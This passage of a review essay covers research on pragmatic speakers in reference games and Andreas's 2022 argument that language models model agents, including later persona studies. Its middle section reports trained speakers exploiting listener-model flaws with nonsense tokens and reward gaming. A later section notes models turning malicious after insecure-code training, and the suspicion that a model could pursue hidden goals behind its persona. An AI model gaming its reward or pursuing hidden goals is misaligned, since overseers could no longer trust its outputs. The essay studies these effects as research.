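Models did better as listeners when they could draw on earlier rounds. Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, gave four open-weights models (Gemma 3 27B, Kimi VL A3B, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B and Llama 3.2 11B) descriptions of 12 abstract shapes from games between people. With no history, the models barely beat the 8% expected from guessing, and people did far better. With earlier rounds of the same game, the models' accuracy rose to about 80%. Rounds from other games raised it only to between 30% and 50%, so the models were using phrases that particular players had settled on. The models had an advantage over the human participants, who learned whether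 each guess was right but not the correct answer.

All the models in these image tests were at least a year old by late 2026, and most were small, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

### Training the reasoning into one network

The compiled speaker of 2016 was meant to work without a listener. It was trained to imitate sentences from the reasoning speaker, but it did little better than S0. White, Mu and Goodman (2020), in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, trained a speaker without imitation. The speaker writes a description, a fixed listener model responds, and training adjusts the speaker's weights to make the right response more probable and the description shorter. The speaker never compares alternative descriptions, and it doesn't need the listener after training.

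In Monroe and colleagues' colour game, a separate listener model chose correctly 94% of the time with this speaker, compared with 67% for a literal speaker. This speaker also outperformed a version of the 2016 method that rescored five samples. But it scored higher than descriptions written by people, which is suspicious because the scores came from a neural network. Its wording was also less like normal English than the rescoring speaker's.

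In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested a more recent version of the method on people. They had copies of Gemma-3-12B play repeated games with each other and trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that the listener model understood. In games about photographs with human listeners, messages became 41% shorter over the course of a game while success rose by about 15%. A speaker trained only for success was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and it did not improve as the game went on. For photographs, the training required no human examples of the game, so it achieved much of what the compiled speaker was meant to do.

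Wright and Suhr rewarded Molmo according to where a listener model predicted that people would look. The paper's two headline results came from different speakers. One reached 80.0% success with an average of 9.5 words, and the other averaged 4.0 words but reached 75.5%, about the same as Molmo before training. A speaker rewarded only for whether an ordinary listener model found the target reached 86.0%, but averaged 18.1 words. Human descriptions reached 92.5% with an average of 3.4 words.

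A result in the paper's appendix favours the direct approach. Wright and Suhr trained Molmo on about 90 human-written descriptions from a standard reference-game collection. With another model, Qwen2.5-VL, as the listener, this speaker succeeded 60.3% of the time, averaging 3.3 words. The best gaze-trained speaker, by the paper's combined measure of success and length, succeeded 54.2% of the time, averaging 5.2 words. Adding gaze training to the speaker trained on human descriptions made it worse. Two of the four test sets came from the same collection as the 90 descriptions, and no people judged this comparison. However, Andreas and Klein had objected to the direct approach because suitable data was scarce, and someone could write 90 descriptions in an afternoon. A large pretrained model seems to need far less of such data than the networks of 2016 did.

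### Speakers that exploit their listeners

The 2016 speaker chose from only 100 sentences, which limited its chances of finding one that exploited a flaw in its listener. A speaker trained against a listener makes many thousands of attempts, and training reinforces those that succeed, even if they succeed by exploiting a flaw.

Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, repeated the training method of White and colleagues on a game with three pictures of coloured shapes, but replaced the 15-word vocabulary with the 51,000 tokens of the language model GPT-2. In new games, the speaker succeeded 94% of the time with the listener it had trained with, but 36% of the time with a listener trained separately for the same task. Guessing would give 33%. Only about 1% of the speaker's tokens came from the game's vocabulary.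 It had found strings of irrelevant words that its own listener happened to respond to correctly.

This happened because the listener gave confident answers to nonsense. Wang and colleagues replaced it with the average of up to 30 listeners trained on different data. These listeners agreed about real descriptions but disagreed about nonsense, so nonsense no longer received a high score. The speaker then did much better with new listeners, and about 48% of its tokens came from the game's vocabulary.

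The problem persists with large pretrained models. When Wright and Suhr trained speakers with an ordinary listener model, one sometimes gave bare image coordinates, which the listener model could interpret but people could not. Another put double spaces in 53% of its descriptions, perhaps because the extra tokens gave the listener more chances to find the target. Wright and Suhr limited such behaviour by penalising speakers for drifting too far from the original Molmo. This penalty does the same job as S0's score in the 2016 formula. Without it, one speaker's descriptions shrank to one or two tokens.

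Choosing among only 32 clues still leaves a speaker some room to exploit the listener model. In the Wavelength results, Qwen3 rated its own rescored clues as better than the human ones, while people found them worse. The reversal was sharper in the gaze experiments, where one speaker earned its reward when the listener's predicted gaze first reached the target, even if it then moved away. This training raised success from 45.7% to 54.2% with Qwen2.5-VL as the listener, but success with human listeners fell from 75.2% to 73.3%.

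## Andreas's 2022 case that language models model agents, and its link to 2016

Andreas and Klein gave their 2016 speaker its purpose, which was to make a listener pick the target. A language model trained only to predict the next token has no purpose of this kind, and the text it learns from rarely comes with a record of what each writer believed or wanted. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that such a model can still learn a good deal about writers' states of mind. He makes two claims:

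- **C1:** While predicting text, current language models (LMs) sometimes form rough, incomplete representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced it, and of other people it mentions.
- **C2:** These representations then shape what the model writes, much as a person's state of mind shapes what the person says.

Andreas calls a system a model of agents if it predicts how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions relate to what the agent says or does. In his account, language models have beliefs and goals only in the sense that a robot's route planner or mapping software has them, and he does not claim that they are generally human-like.

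### From a state of mind to a text

Andreas borrows an account of action from the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent has beliefs about the current state of the world and desires about its future state, and from these it forms intentions about what to do. Some are communicative intentions, which concern what to get across to other people so that they will act in ways that serve the agent's desires. On this account, a collection of texts arises in three steps:

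1. A population supplies an agent with beliefs *B* and desires *D*, with probability p(B, D).
2. The agent forms a communicative intention *I*, with probability p(I | B, D).
3. The agent expresses it in an utterance *U*, with probability p(U | I).

The training data contains only the utterances. The probability of each one is a sum over all the states of mind that could have produced it:

p(U) = Σ p(B, D) × p(I | B, D) × p(U | I)

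Training fits an LM to this total. The data don't label *B*, *D* or *I*, but a model that can infer them will predict the text better. Andreas gives the example of a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". If the model happens to choose "sentient" as the next word, it then has to write like someone who believes rutabagas are sentient, even though it did not start out with that belief. A plausible ending depends on what else such a person would think.

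Andreas admits that this is a simplification. Some text expresses no particular intention, and automated processes produce some of it.

### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas invented an encyclopedia to show how a model could learn about authors that nobody has labelled. The encyclopedia has three equally common types of author. A authors believe one set of statements, B authors believe a different set, and O authors believe everything in both sets, including any contradictions. Each article has one author and is a list of statements that the author believes.

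Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small language model on them without identifying their authors. The model was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the text, called its hidden state.

The results supported both claims. A simple classifier could identify the author's type 98% of the time from the hidden state at the fifth token of a new article (C1). When Andreas started the model with the average hidden state from A articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text the rest of the time (C2).

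The 98% figure is about as high as it could be, according to a calculation not in Andreas's paper. Suppose A and B have no statements in common and are the same size, each statement is a single token, and authors choose statements independently at random. An A author always writes A-statements, while an O author writes five A-statements in a row with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. After five A-statements, the author is therefore 32 times as likely to be an A author as an O author, so the probability of an A author is 32/33, or about 97%.

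A perfect reader would misidentify the author only when an O author's first five statements all came from the same set, which happens for one O author in 16. Since O authors write a third of the articles, the reader would be wrong about one article in 48, or right about 98% of the time. On these assumptions, the hidden state contained nearly all the information the text gave about its author.

### Evidence from real text

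Andreas then reviews three earlier experiments. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single number in its hidden state predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing this "sentiment neuron" at its highest or lowest value made the model write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Some of these reviews were badly ungrammatical, and liking or disliking a product is among the simplest communicative intentions.

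Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for a language model's beliefs about the state of the world, using text adventure games and instructions for mixing the contents of beakers. A simple classifier could predict an object's current state from the model's representation of the words that mentioned it, with up to 97% accuracy. After the researchers edited a beaker's representation to make it empty, the model never wrote an instruction to pour that beaker out.

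In the 2024 lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas qualified the 97% figure, explaining that it came from the adventure games. With the beakers, the classifier was right about 76% of the time, and assuming that nothing changed would have scored 63%. He added that other researchers had since shown the beaker task to be too easy, although newer models could also do a much harder version, especially if their training data included computer code.

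The remaining experiment concerns desires. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) wrote TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. An LM answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave away answers to the test questions.

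This is weaker evidence than that from the other two experiments, because it shows only that the prompt changed the output, not what the model represented internally. The helpful prompt also stated the author's goal outright, so the model had little to infer. Even with that prompt, 42% of the answers were wrong.

Andreas acknowledges such failures. His paper opens with a passage generated by a version of GPT-3, in which the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then remembers her always making it for them as a child. Each sentence is fine on its own, but nobody with consistent beliefs would write both. He also cites studies in which LMs handled negation poorly and failed to keep track of which things a text had introduced.

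Andreas suggests three causes. Without labels for writers' intentions, a model may learn the wrong hidden explanation for why texts differ. He thinks even a small number of documents annotated with their writers' beliefs and goals might help. The LMs of 2022 could take in only a few thousand tokens at a time, far too few to describe a person's whole state of mind. Planning often requires a branching search of unlimited length, which a network with a fixed number of layers cannot carry out in general. Letting a model write out intermediate steps eases this problem, but Andreas notes that the steps use up space needed for describing the agent.

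### Can text alone teach intention?

The best-known objection to C1 came before the paper, from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). They argue that a system trained only on linguistic form, such as text, cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to convey, and they hold that understanding those intentions requires knowledge from outside language.

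In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) recount the thought experiment behind this view. A brilliant octopus taps into the messages between two people, learns their patterns and starts to impersonate one of them. The impersonation fails when the other person asks how to use sticks to fend off a bear, because the octopus knows nothing about bears or sticks except how people use the words.

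Andreas answers such arguments by arguing that intentions leave traces in text. Most documents are fairly consistent with one writer's state of mind, so inferring that state helps a model predict the rest of the document. The toy encyclopedia contradicts itself, as the internet does, but the LSTM still learned to tell its authors apart. Sahlgren and Carlsson had similarly argued that if meaning affects form, a model can learn those effects by observing form.

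This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that text contains no information about intentions. It is less effective against the claim that a text-only model does not know what words refer to. The LSTM would have done just as well if Andreas had replaced every statement with a meaningless code, because it only needed to learn which statements appear together.

This is enough to count as a belief by Andreas's definition. He counts part of a system's state as a belief if it carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed, and he looks for representations that affect the output as an author's beliefs would. Bender and Koller also want a connection to the world, so part of the dispute is about the word "belief". In the 2024 lecture, Andreas said there may be no sharp line between a very good model of how words depend on each other and a simulation of the world. He placed LMs between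 maps and orreries, the clockwork models of the solar system that can show where the planets will be next.

### Tests in newer models

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) cite Andreas as one source of their theory of AI assistants. They propose that LMs learn to simulate many characters, or personas, from their original training text, and that further training, called post-training, then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

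Andreas wrote in 2022 that there was no reason to expect a language model as a whole to believe anything, because any beliefs it expressed belonged to the author it was simulating. An assistant simulates roughly the same author every time, so C1 would mean something different for it.

Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic find support for the theory in how training generalizes. Models trained to slip insecure code into their answers can go on to express a desire to harm people. Training on the same code does not have this effect if the user's request asks for insecure code. A model that infers an author from the text would be expected to react differently to the two cases, because someone who inserts a security flaw unasked is probably careless or malicious.

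Other studies suggest that post-training builds on representations of people the model already has. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that classifiers can read emotion from LMs equally well before and after post-training, a modern counterpart to the sentiment neuron. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), models trained on third-person stories about human characters took on some of those characters' traits when acting as the Assistant, although the stories did not describe the Assistant.

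The most direct recent test of C2 is *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026). Models that had learned to see themselves as worthless expressed needs of their own less often than models that had learned to see themselves as worthy, by 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points in most comparisons. But several other measures, such as confidence, depended only on whether the belief was positive or negative. One measure changed in the opposite direction to the prediction, and conformity did not change. The beliefs did affect behaviour, but often less specifically than a person's beliefs would.

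Researchers have also tested personas assigned by a prompt. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a classifier matched LM agents' posts and comments to the correct persona out of 43 in 32.6% of cases, compared with 2.3% by chance. The personas therefore affected the text, but the classifier used words and strings of letters, so it may have detected a persona's favourite topics rather than any beliefs.

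In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs. They also find that the beliefs inferred for a model generally predict its outputs better when the model is more capable, which favours Andreas's view that better language modelling would bring better models of agents.

A model can also represent something without acting on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied LMs moving around simple grid worlds described in text. The models often represented the state of the world and the value of different actions more reliably than their behaviour suggested. Andreas had described a similar gap in his 2024 lecture. A model might have the information that the singer Sting is not a police officer and still answer yes when asked whether he is one.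 C2 therefore holds only some of the time, as Andreas's examples of failure had suggested.

Attributing beliefs and desires to LMs is also difficult because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, several different sets of beliefs and goals may predict the same behaviour equally well. People's actions help to settle what they really think, but an LM in an ordinary conversation does little besides talk.

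A result reported by Marks and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the idea that an LM simply simulates the author of a text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a task the model tends to prefer, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, which it tends to avoid. Asked to continue the user's message, the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. A model that was only simulating the user should have given them about equal probabilities, and the model did not show this bias before post-training. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected how the model continued the user's message.

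Marks and colleagues do not know how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from its persona. Some people think the LM only simulates the Assistant, while others suspect it has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them. Andreas's 2022 paper does not settle this, because C1 and C2 are about the agents an LM represents and do not rule out other influences on what it writes.

### What Andreas has said since

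Andreas's later public work has focused more on the consistency of the model itself. The notice for his October 2025 talk at Harvard, *Belief, Uncertainty, and Truth in Language Models* (Berkman Klein Center, 2025), describes LMs that model themselves as well as the world, and learn to give answers that agree with each other and to express the right amount of confidence.

Lance Eliot's Forbes account of the talk describes one such method, by Damani, Puri, Andreas and colleagues. The model states how confident it is in each answer, and training rewards it for being right and for matching its confidence to its accuracy. Ordinary training, which rewards only correctness, rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer, and so encourages bluffing.

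In Andreas's 2022 account, a language model could be expected to contradict itself when simulating different authors. Such contradictions matter more in an assistant, because users expect it to be consistent. According to Eliot, Andreas also asked how LMs should communicate uncertainty so that users form an accurate picture of the model. That question is similar to the concern of the 2016 paper, since it involves choosing words for their effect on a listener's beliefs.

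### How close is the 2022 paper to the 2016 system?

The two approaches are most alike in what they learn from data, and neither needs examples of the final behaviour. In 2016, S0 learned from ordinary captions how to describe a scene, and the system added the goal of helping a listener separately, when it scored S0's sentences. In 2022, Andreas suggested that training on text gives an LM a general ability to turn states of mind into words. Producing goal-directed language might then only require translating an outside goal into the LM's representation of intentions.

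There is also a mathematical resemblance between an LM that infers an author and the pragmatic listener (L1) of RSA. Both can use Bayes' rule, which combines how likely an explanation was beforehand with how well it accounts for the evidence. Here *a* stands for an author's state of mind and *t* for the text so far:

- Pragmatic listener: L1(o | w) ∝ P(o) × S1(w | o)
- Ideal language model: p(a | t) ∝ p(a) × p(t | a)

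Five A-statements count against an O author, who would probably have included a B-statement by then, just as the word "blue" counted against the blue circle. The LM then takes one more step and predicts the next token by averaging over the possible authors, giving more weight to the more likely ones. Real LMs may only approximate this calculation.

But the 2016 system had no L1, the listener that infers a speaker's intention. Andreas and Klein told their speaker which scene to describe, so it had no intention to infer, and it chose its words by modelling a listener. The 2022 LM infers an author and does not need to model a listener. The encyclopedia's authors do not write for anyone in particular, yet the LSTM learned to imitate them.

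In the terms of the 2016 paper, a language model trained on text follows the direct approach, because it learns by imitating what people wrote. It may still write informatively, since many of those people were thinking of their readers. But Qiu and colleagues got better clues in their Wavelength experiments when they added an explicit listener, so the 2016 method was still useful.

Andreas also did not present the 2022 paper as a continuation of the earlier work. Its references include neither the 2016 paper nor RSA. Both papers cite Grice, the 2016 paper for his maxims of conversation and the 2022 paper for his account of what it is for a speaker to mean something. When The Gradient Podcast's *Jacob Andreas* (2024) covered the 2022 paper, the episode's reading list included ten of his papers from 2013 to 2022, but not the one from 2016. Both papers divide the work between learned models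 and outside goals, but the reasoning runs from intention to words in 2016 and from words to intention in 2022.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) combines a learned model with explicit reasoning about minds. An LM reads a description of a situation and writes a model of a rational agent, including its possible beliefs and goals and the effort its actions would take. A separate calculation uses this model to infer what the agent believes and wants. As in 2016, a learned model proposes possibilities and explicit reasoning chooses among them, but here the reasoning is about the states of mind that Andreas wrote about in 2022.
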